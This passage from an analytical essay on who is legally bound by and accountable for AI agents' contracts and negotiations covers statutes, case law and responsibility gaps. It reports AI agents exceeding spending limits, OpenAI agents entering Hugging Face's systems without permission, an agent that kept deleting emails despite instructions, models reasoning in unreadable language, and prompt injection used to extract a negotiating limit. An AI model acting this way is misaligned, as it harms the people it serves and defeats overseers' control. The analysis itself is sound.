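If A and B in the tariff case were companies and the overnight message had accepted a price, B would be in a much stronger position. Under treaty law, B has to find a person with authority who consented, whereas contract law depends mostly on what one side communicated to the other. For more than 25 years, statutes have allowed contracts that no person on either side has read.

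Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent buy components and tells it to pay at most 90 euros a unit, which is what other suppliers charge. The agent agrees to buy 1,000 units at 110 euros from a seller who does not know about the limit. The manufacturer has promised 110,000 euros for goods it could have bought for 90,000, a loss of 20,000 euros. If the contract is valid, refusing delivery would not avoid the loss, because the seller could resell the goods at 90 euros and claim the difference.

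### Statutes on contracts made by machines

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which the Uniform Law Commission drafted and every state except New York has enacted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or what terms resulted.

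Section 9 attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' commentary gives the example of a computer whose owner has programmed it to order goods when stock data fall within certain parameters. The manufacturer's case is harder, because its AI agent ignored the parameter that mattered most. But the drafters described an electronic agent as a tool, and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might learn and act autonomously, and left courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

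Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract in interstate or foreign commerce cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain when an action is attributable, so courts have to look to other law.

The UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications in international contracts has a rule similar to section 14 for businesses in different countries. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2026), which drafted the convention, lists Singapore and Russia among the parties. China has signed but not ratified it, and the United States has done neither.

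Both UETA and the convention let a person withdraw an input error, such as ordering 100 units instead of 10, if the other side's system gave no chance to correct it. Only human beings can use these rules, so they do not help the manufacturer, whose software made the error.

### The UNCITRAL model law

The statutes above were written for programs that follow fixed rules. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, also covers systems with unpredictable output, such as language models. A model law has no force until a state enacts it.

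Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. In its official guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. The person does not need to have known what the system was doing, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

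The manufacturer deployed the AI agent, set its limit and would have received the components, so the purchase at 110 euros is the manufacturer's act. The company that hosts the model is probably not responsible for the purchase, even though it controls much of the technology the agent runs on.

Attribution only identifies the person behind an action. Other law determines the consequences, and Article 8 offers one way out. Under this article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions are met:

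- The party that used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The manufacturer would fail the second condition. A price 22% above the going rate is high, but a buyer in a hurry might well pay it. The manufacturer may not meet the first condition either. In experiments, AI agents have already overspent their users' budgets, so a court might find that a careful firm would have expected this. As such failures become better known, firms will find it harder to call them unexpected.

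Article 8 is optional. According to UNCITRAL's guide, some people who worked on the law thought that existing rules could deal with unexpected actions, and that a special rule might interfere with those rules. Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual policy that the same contract law should apply whether people deal on paper or by computer. The case for including it is that some legal systems may have no adequate rule of their own.

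No state appears to have adopted the model law. UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 shows which states have enacted its older model laws but has no column for this one. A state could still have adopted it, because UNCITRAL lists only the enactments it has heard of, as it notes for one of the older laws.

Mauritius legislated on the subject in May 2026, but its *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* follows the 2005 convention instead. It recognises contracts between automated systems and lets people withdraw input errors, but has no rule on attribution or unexpected actions. It takes effect only on dates that the government sets by proclamation.

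In July 2026 UNCITRAL included automated contracting in its future work. Companies can also use their own contracts to settle who is bound and who pays. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. The manufacturer could have avoided its problem with a single term saying that no order is final until a named employee confirms it.

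### Whose knowledge counts when algorithms trade

Even when it is clear whose contract it is, a court may set it aside because of a mistake. The rules on mistake usually depend on what people knew, so they are hard to apply when two programs made the deal overnight. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working properly, which left few offers on the market. Quoine's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

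That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software had a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a normal price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the two customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known this. Four of the five judges disagreed. They held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances rather than about a term of the contract.

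The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case they were wrong on the first point. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected his choices. The judges asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also took into account anything that he or the person running the software learned before the contract was made.

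Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed the software, had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect the firm in unusual conditions. Quoine's defence of mistake therefore failed.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. The morning after the trades, B2C2's Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that B2C2 should not keep a windfall it had immediately recognised as an error.

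The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent that runs on a language model. The person who told the agent to get the best price probably had no view about any particular figure, and the model's developer knew even less about the deal. The most useful part of the test concerns what the person running the system knew, for example whether the seller's sales manager saw an obviously wrong offer and let the program accept it.

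Mance's test seems better suited to AI negotiators because it does not require a court to find anyone's intentions in the software. Its drawback is uncertainty. As the majority pointed out, the parties had chosen to trade without either of them reviewing the terms first, and Mance's approach would let a court review those terms afterwards.

### The overpriced components

The manufacturer has to pay for its components under each of the main legal approaches. These approaches differ much more if the AI agent agrees to 900 euros a unit, ten times the going rate.

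| Legal approach | At 110 euros | At 900 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution to the deployer under Article 7 | The manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays, unless another rule helps |
| The same, with the optional Article 8 | The manufacturer pays | The seller probably cannot enforce the deal |
| Agency law, with apparent authority | The manufacturer pays | The seller probably cannot enforce the deal |
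| Mistake, as the *Quoine* majority saw it | The manufacturer pays | The manufacturer pays, unless the seller's side foresaw such errors and exploited them |
| Mistake, as Mance saw it | The manufacturer pays | The seller probably cannot enforce the deal |

Under agency law, a human buyer with a limit of 90 euros would have had no actual authority to pay 110. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* also recognises apparent authority, which exists when the other side reasonably believes that someone has authority and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Putting an employee in charge of purchasing is enough, even if the employee has a secret limit. The Vienna Convention's rule on undisclosed limits has a similar effect for treaties.

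If a court applied the same rule to the AI agent, the seller could rely on the fact that the manufacturer had let the agent send orders from the company's purchasing address. The seller could not reasonably believe that the manufacturer had authorised a price of 900 euros. If the seller had used prompt injection to extract the 90 euro limit, it could not rely on apparent authority at 110 euros either, because it would have known that the agent was exceeding its instructions.

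A human buyer who ignored the limit could owe the manufacturer the 20,000 euros. An AI agent has no money unless the law gives it assets of its own, so the manufacturer bears the loss if it cannot recover the money from someone else.

Mistake is the weakest argument at a price of 110 euros, because no one at the manufacturer knew the price and so no one was mistaken about it. American law is somewhat more flexible than the majority's approach in *Quoine*. It can excuse a party that was wrong about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. But it does not excuse a party that went ahead knowing its information was limited, and a seller could argue that anyone who lets software buy goods unsupervised has done that.

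The manufacturer also has to act quickly when it discovers the purchase. If it accepts the components and uses them in its products, it will probably have approved the deal, whatever defence it had before.

### Whether agency law needs a person on the agent's side

The main objection to applying agency law to AI agents is that it requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, and software can neither consent to being an agent nor be held responsible for disobedience. On this view, an AI agent cannot have authority, so it makes no sense for a court to ask what authority it had.

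Courts don't need agency law to hold the deployer to the contract, since UETA and the model law do so by treating the system as a tool. The weakness of this approach is that a tool has no authority to exceed, so everything it does counts as its user's act, including a purchase at 900 euros. The user then has to get out of the contract through the doctrine of mistake or a rule like Article 8.

Another reply is that apparent authority does not depend on the agent's consent. A company that dismisses a salesperson without telling its customers may have to honour orders the salesperson keeps taking, although the agency relationship has ended. The *Restatement*'s definition of apparent authority covers "an agent or other actor" for this reason. The drafters were surely thinking of human actors, but the rule protects the other side's reasonable belief, and a belief can be just as reasonable when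 the actor is a program.

An agent can bind a principal even if the agent can't be held responsible for the deal. A child too young to make a binding contract for themselves can make one for an adult. In Roman law, a slave who ran a shop could bind the owner without being a legal person.

The objection is right about the agent's own duties, because nobody can sue a program for disobedience. It is a much weaker reason to ignore apparent authority. Courts could apply that part of agency law by analogy, which would protect sellers who rely on ordinary orders and deployers whose systems do something no sensible seller would believe the deployer had authorised.

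### Air Canada's chatbot

A company might argue in its defence that its AI system is separate from it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after their grandmother died. According to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*, the airline's chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares.

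In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

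Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

Other courts do not have to follow a small claims decision, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The claim was also for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence to such a claim. The manufacturer could not use that defence if it refused to pay for the components, because a buyer owes the price however carefully it chose its software.

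The decision is therefore most relevant to AI negotiators that invent facts. If the seller's AI agent falsely told the manufacturer that the components had a safety certificate, the seller could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

### Claims against the developer

The manufacturer may try to recover the 20,000 euros from the company that supplied its AI agent, most obviously under the contract between them, which UNCITRAL's model law does not affect. But suppliers' standard terms often limit their liability to a sum such as the previous year's fees, and a supplier is unlikely to promise that its system will always follow instructions. A negligence claim is harder still, because courts in England and most American states seldom award damages for purely financial loss in such claims.

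The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it was defective.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

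The directive does not help the manufacturer, because only natural persons can claim under it. A consumer who had overpaid in the same way would also fail, because the directive does not cover financial loss on its own. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people do not use exclusively for professional purposes, so it might help someone who became ill because their AI agent ordered the wrong medicine.

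The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered companies as well as individuals. Liability would have required fault. If a claimant proved that the developer or user of an AI system had broken a duty of care, and that this had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

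The directive would probably have helped the manufacturer little. It would have made the link between the fault and the output easier to prove, but the manufacturer would still have had to identify a duty meant to protect buyers from overpaying.

California has taken a narrower approach. Under a 2025 law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim, and defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The supplier could therefore still point out that the manufacturer had let the AI agent spend money without a technical cap.

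Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law has a similar rule for contracts. A party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise.

### Inferring human fault from what the system did

Since software has no intentions, some lawyers propose inferring the state of mind or fault of the people behind it from how it operates. UNCITRAL considered a rule of this kind, under which, according to its guide, a person's state of mind could show in the system's design and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. UNCITRAL omitted the rule because legal requirements vary so much between countries, and left judges to decide which factors matter.

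The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards, such as reasonable care, instead of looking for intentions.

Courts already infer fault from accidents in some cases. In 1863, an English court considered a case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. It held that the accident was itself evidence of negligence, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. The warehouse owner then had to explain what had happened.

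This reasoning works because one person controlled the barrel. Several people influence what an AI agent does, so the purchase at 110 euros shows that something went wrong but not whose fault it was. The model may have lost track of the limit during a long negotiation, which would suggest the developer was at fault. The manufacturer may have put the limit only in the written instructions, when it could have made the payment system reject any order above 90 euros. Or the seller may have hidden an instruction in one of its messages.

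The argument for inferring fault is strongest against the manufacturer, because a spending cap is easy to set and the risk is well known. If the manufacturer sued its supplier, a court could reduce or reject the claim because of the manufacturer's own carelessness.

The manufacturer would need records of the messages, the instructions and the system's steps to blame anyone else. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs among the information that a law might require companies to disclose, but Article 9 of the model law leaves any such requirement to other rules. The guide also acknowledges that the parties may be unable to get this information when an outside supplier runs the system, so the manufacturer could be suing a company that holds most of the evidence.

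## What the accountability gap consists of

Courts can usually identify someone who has to pay for an AI agent's mistake, such as the manufacturer in the case of the overpriced components. But the manufacturer may never learn why its agent overspent or whose fault it was. Whether that counts as an accountability gap depends on what accountability involves besides payment.

### Answering to a forum

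The public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be fines or calls for a minister's resignation, but bad publicity alone may count.

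A ministry that publishes all its documents is transparent, but it is accountable only if some forum can examine them and question the ministry. The obligation to explain may be informal, as long as the actor is not free to say whatever it likes. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at what someone has done, from control in general, which can work in advance, as a mandate does.

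Someone can be accountable without being to blame. A minister, for example, may have to answer to parliament for the mistake of an official she has never met. Conversely, a programmer who knowingly left a fault in a system may never have to answer to anyone. Philosophers writing about AI have mostly asked whether anyone deserves blame, and they use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where no one does. Either gap can exist without the other.

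### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between different actions.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does, because its behaviour changes with what it encounters.
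3. It is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for those acts.
4. Nobody else had enough control either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a vehicle on Mars that records how easily it crosses different terrain and steers accordingly. If it drives into a hole, the operator on Earth can say that nobody commanded it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it had collected itself. Another example is a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting.

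Developers usually finish training a language model before they release it, so A's AI agent may not have learned anything during the talks. The second premise still applies to it because, as Matthias also argues, a neural network contains no readable list of what it has learned. People can only test it on examples, and no set of examples could include every message that B might send.

The third premise is weaker, because people can control a risk without controlling each outcome. The lift manufacturer cannot predict a particular delay, but it knows some will happen. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. Matthias also thinks that society cannot do without learning machines, and that people cannot supervise machines that are too fast for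 them or have better information.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told American senators in September 2026 that AI agents often do so much, so quickly, that people cannot supervise them in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

Tariff talks are different because governments negotiated tariffs for centuries without AI agents, and A had no need to answer B within seconds or overnight. Whoever let the agent accept an offer without waiting until morning controlled that decision, so Matthias's argument does little to excuse them.

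### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the term covers four connected problems, and that Matthias described only one of them, a gap in culpability. In a culpability gap, something has gone wrong but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, because nobody intended the outcome and nobody could reasonably have foreseen or prevented it. For example, the official who wrote A's mandate could say that it forbade exactly what happened.

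Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to explain it to the patient. Similarly, if a colleague asked A's chief trade negotiator why A had made a concession, the negotiator might be able to say only that the system made it.

Bovens writes about public accountability, the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum. AI can weaken it by moving decisions from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on American welfare systems, where contractors could not or would not explain their software's mistakes. A's ministry would have a similar problem if its supplier treated the AI agent's design as a trade secret.

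Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A gap opens when the people who build or use AI do not recognise this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. In A, the programmers might have assumed that trade officials would check every offer, while the trade officials assumed that the programmers had made offers below 5% impossible.

The distinctions are useful because the gaps have different causes, some of them older than AI. Companies and bureaucracies could already spread a decision over so many people that nobody seemed to be at fault. But the four gaps are not independent. If A's programmers should have asked who was checking the offers, their failure of active responsibility makes them culpable, so there is no culpability gap. The gaps in active responsibility and culpability both remain only if the programmers had a good excuse for not asking.

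### Nobody to punish, or the wrong person

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher describes another mismatch. When someone causes harm, people want to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it, and psychological experiments suggest that this desire is strong. Robots will cause more harm as they do more, but a robot lacks the moral capacities to deserve punishment. Its makers may not deserve it either, because Danaher thinks retribution requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. In those cases, people will look for someone to punish when nobody deserves it.

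Danaher considers this gap harder to close than a gap in compensation. The law can make a company pay without proof of fault, or a public fund can compensate the victims, but neither gives people somebody to punish. If nobody deserves punishment, nobody should be punished, and the problem is what frustrated people may do instead.

In the tariff case, the ministry's failure to install a technical limit might be careless but not grossly negligent. Voters would probably be angry about losing 40 million euros a year, but more likely to demand a resignation than a prison sentence. The retribution gap should matter more when AI systems kill or injure people.

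The frustration can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in highly automated systems after which people blamed someone who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the ethnography organisation EPIC explains, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

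Elish's cases include the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control within minutes.

A's ministry might have assigned a junior official to watch the talks overnight, with dozens of messages an hour to follow and no way to hold one back. Dismissing that official would give parliament and the newspapers someone to blame, but it would not close the accountability gap, because the official could not have stopped the message and had no say in how the ministry set up the system.

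A minister who resigns is in a different position, even if she knew just as little about the 3%, because she had the power to forbid such an arrangement and accepted an office whose holder answers for the whole ministry. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability. He thinks it fairer to judge each official by their own contribution, but that requires knowing what each of them did.

### Who can question A about the 3%

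In the tariff case, four forums might want an explanation from A.

| Forum | What it can ask | What it can do | What it may not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B | Does the 3% bind A? | End talks, impose countermeasures for a breach, or sue if a court has jurisdiction | The reason A's system accepted |
| A's parliament | Why did the ministry use the AI agent, and who set its limits? | Censure the minister, change the law or cut the budget | An explanation that the minister herself does not have |
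| A's courts | Did officials have legal authority and follow the law? | Annul decisions, award damages or, rarely, convict | A person at fault |
| Affected importers | Which rate applies, and from when? | Complain publicly, lobby or go to court | An answer, unless a court or parliament takes up the matter |

B has the least interest in the ministry's inner workings. If the 3% binds A and A charges it, B has no complaint. If A disowns the deal, B will want to know who was authorised to do what, but it has no general right to learn A's motives. The law on state responsibility lets B treat A as a single actor, regardless of which official made the mistake.

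Parliament is closer to the problem because it is part of a chain of delegation. Voters choose members of parliament, who give powers to ministers, who pass some of those powers on to officials. Accountability runs back along the same chain. Bovens notes that officials at the bottom of the chain are only actors, never forums. A ministry that lets an AI agent choose the terms adds a step to the chain, but the agent cannot account for itself to the official above it as a subordinate can.

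Courts can apply the most precise standards, but they may find that nobody broke any. An official who had legal power to run the talks, followed the ministry's procedures and wrote a clear limit into the mandate may have done nothing unlawful. An audit office could go further and criticise the procedures themselves as wasteful, but would usually have to leave any sanctions to parliament.

Importers gain from a lower tariff, so they would object mainly if A reversed it. An importer who had ordered goods worth 10 million euros while customs was charging 3% would expect to pay 300,000 euros in duty, but would owe 500,000 if A went back to 5% before the goods arrived. Firms in A that make the same product would object to the lower tariff. Bovens calls accountability to such groups social accountability, but doubts that it always counts as accountability, since the groups often have no power to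 judge or impose sanctions.

### Why the AI agent conceded

Even if a court has ruled that the 3% rate binds country A, and A charges it, A's parliament will still want to know why the AI agent accepted it.

A committee could ask a human negotiator why they accepted a term. The answer might be self-serving, but the committee could compare it with cables and colleagues' recollections, and the negotiator would risk their career by lying. If asked the same question, an AI agent would give a fluent answer, but that answer would be new text written after the event and would not necessarily describe what led the agent to accept the term.

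Some models write out their reasoning before they act. A saved copy would be better evidence, but it may not be readable. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. He replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand.

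A ministry can repeat a negotiation conducted by software, which it cannot do with one conducted by a diplomat. If it has kept the messages, the instructions and the same version of the model, it can run the talks a hundred times without one of B's messages and see whether the agent still accepts 3%. This might show that the message caused the concession. It would not give the agent's reasons in the sense that a person has reasons, but it could be more reliable than a diplomat's memory.

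The cause determines who should answer. A hidden instruction in B's message would make B the wrongdoer and could give A grounds to challenge the treaty for fraud. If the mandate was ambiguous, the official who wrote it should answer for it. If the model tends to treat limits as preferences, A needs to talk to the supplier and should stop using the agent in its other negotiations. A court's ruling that the deal binds A doesn't establish the cause or who should answer for it, and taxpayers, who had no say in using the agent, pay the 40 million euros a year.

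### Whether people answer for choosing to deploy

Several writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. MacIntosh (2017), discussing autonomous weapons, points out that people have always appointed others to act for them without directly controlling them, and that morality and law have well-developed rules for this. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who decides whether to use an autonomous weapon can control whether it inflicts harm, even though the weapon selects the targets. Daniel Tigard, also a philosopher, argues that our ways of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

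Lawyers often hold a similar view. Aaron Rieke, a former US Federal Trade Commission official, told a panel in October 2026 that "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company" (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

This reply is convincing when somebody chose the harmful act or could easily have expected it. It is harder to apply when nobody ordered or foresaw the act. That seems to have been the case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without permission during testing. Zhao cited this incident as proof that AI agents are actors.

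Branch's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) calls the incident a foreseeable failure of governance. OpenAI chose to develop models with these capabilities, set the aims and conditions of the test, and left off safeguards meant to contain them. Later evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technical review found the company had missed several signs of similar behaviour. OpenAI can be at fault for the risk even if nobody foresaw that the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems.

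The incident is therefore a weaker example of a responsibility gap than it first appears. A better test would be a developer that had seen no warnings and taken every precaution known at the time, but whose agent still did something entirely new. That developer could explain its choices to a forum and might fairly have to pay for the damage, but it would be hard to say that it deserved blame.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept this result and compare AI systems to bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers did everything they reasonably could, and society tolerates that as long as the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes we know what reasonable care involves. Engineers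 know this for bridges, but nobody has yet settled it for AI agents.

The tariff case does not require a very precise standard. Experiments had already shown agents exceeding their budgets, and A could have required a person to approve any acceptance. The ministry cannot plausibly claim that the breach was unforeseeable, so the deniers are right that somebody in A should answer for it.

They are less convincing about how much this resolves. The decision to deploy the AI agent was the same whether the agent went on to accept 3%, win 6% or lie about a rival offer. If the minister answers only for that decision, she deserves the same judgement in every case, although parliament will probably summon her only after the 3%. She can explain why she took the risk, but not why the agent accepted 3%.

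### Four reasons why nobody answers

People often use "accountability gap" for any case in which nobody answers for what an AI system did, whether the cause is a missing rule, missing evidence, too many contributors or a responsible party that nobody can reach. A new liability law does little about most of these causes.

A rule is missing when the facts are clear and the people are known, but no law makes them liable for what they did. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and no person at OpenAI intended the intrusion. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests negligence may be a better fit, because the company deliberately ran the test with reduced safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause such harm should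 itself be an offence.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told KQED that if a foreign state had intentionally done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". The harm to the company might be the same in both cases, so the only difference is the intent that the rule requires.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators they should consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That would remove the need to prove intent in the most serious cases, but it would not help A, whose only loss is money.

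Courts may also find that existing law is enough. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 under the state's computer-access law. The group asserts in its complaint that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit is without merit. The group wants an order against further unauthorised access rather than damages, so a judgment in its favour might not settle who pays.

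Evidence may be missing even where the rule is clear, for example if B manipulated A's agent but nobody saved the messages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose what happened. According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI published a detailed report, which its spokesperson cited in reply to two senators' inquiries. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify before Congress. By Bovens's definition, a company that can choose which questions to answer is only partly accountable.

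Even when there is a rule and plenty of evidence, responsibility is hard to assign if many people contributed and each person's share is small. A minister approved the AI agent, an official wrote its mandate, a contractor connected it to the ministry's email and a company trained the model, and each can point to the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold the whole organisation to account, as B does when it claims against A. B loses nothing by this, but A still has to work out each person's share internally. Punishing every member of the organisation equally would be quick but usually unfair, though Bovens thinks it can suit small bodies such as a cabinet that decides together.

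Finally, a forum may know who is responsible but be unable to make them answer for it. Soumya Awasthi, writing in Hindustan Times, gives the example of an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code software. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it assessed as backed by the Chinese state, and China rejected the accusation. Awasthi blames the lack of common standards for evidence, but better evidence would not have brought anyone in the group before a court unless the state where they live handed them over or tried them itself.

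A would face a milder version of this problem if a foreign company had built its negotiator. A's parliament could invite the company's engineers to explain why the model ignored the 5%, but could not compel them to come. The minister could only repeat what the company chose to tell her.

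## How humans can oversee an AI negotiator

An official in A's ministry had several chances to prevent the 3% deal, most of them before the AI agent sent its acceptance. Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI agent does. In a treaty negotiation, people can intervene at six points.

| Point of intervention | What the overseer must know | What tends to go wrong |
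|---|---|---|
| Setting the mandate | Which terms matter, and what each is worth | The mandate omits something, or nothing enforces it |
| Approving each offer | What the offer means in light of earlier ones | There are too many offers, and approval becomes a habit |
| Approving the final text | What the state gave up for each clause | The other side has already learned what the state would accept |
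| Ratifying | What else the government could have obtained | Legislators face a choice between the whole treaty and nothing |
| Stopping the agent | That something is going wrong at that moment | The message has already gone |
| Auditing afterwards | What the agent received, sent and had permission to do | Records are missing, or the deal already binds the state |

### Setting the mandate

Oversight takes the least effort before the talks begin, because one decision can govern thousands of messages. But officials have to foresee what the AI agent might give away. If A's mandate mentions only the tariff, the agent could insist on 5% and promise B to drop safety inspections in exchange. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when an objective leaves out something its designer cares about, an AI system will often push the missing item to an extreme.

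Giving an AI negotiator a written limit does not guarantee that it will obey. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A's ministry could enforce its limit with separate software that blocks any outgoing message containing a tariff below 5%. To check a message such as "we accept your last proposal", which contains no figure, the software would have to look up what B last proposed.

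Yan tested whether people without a software background protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the decisions to an AI reviewer. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

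The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action. Members of the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group when asked. A ministry could repeat this mistake by telling its agent to consult an official about any significant concession, which postpones the decision, rather than setting a limit in advance, such as "never below 5%".

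### Approving each offer

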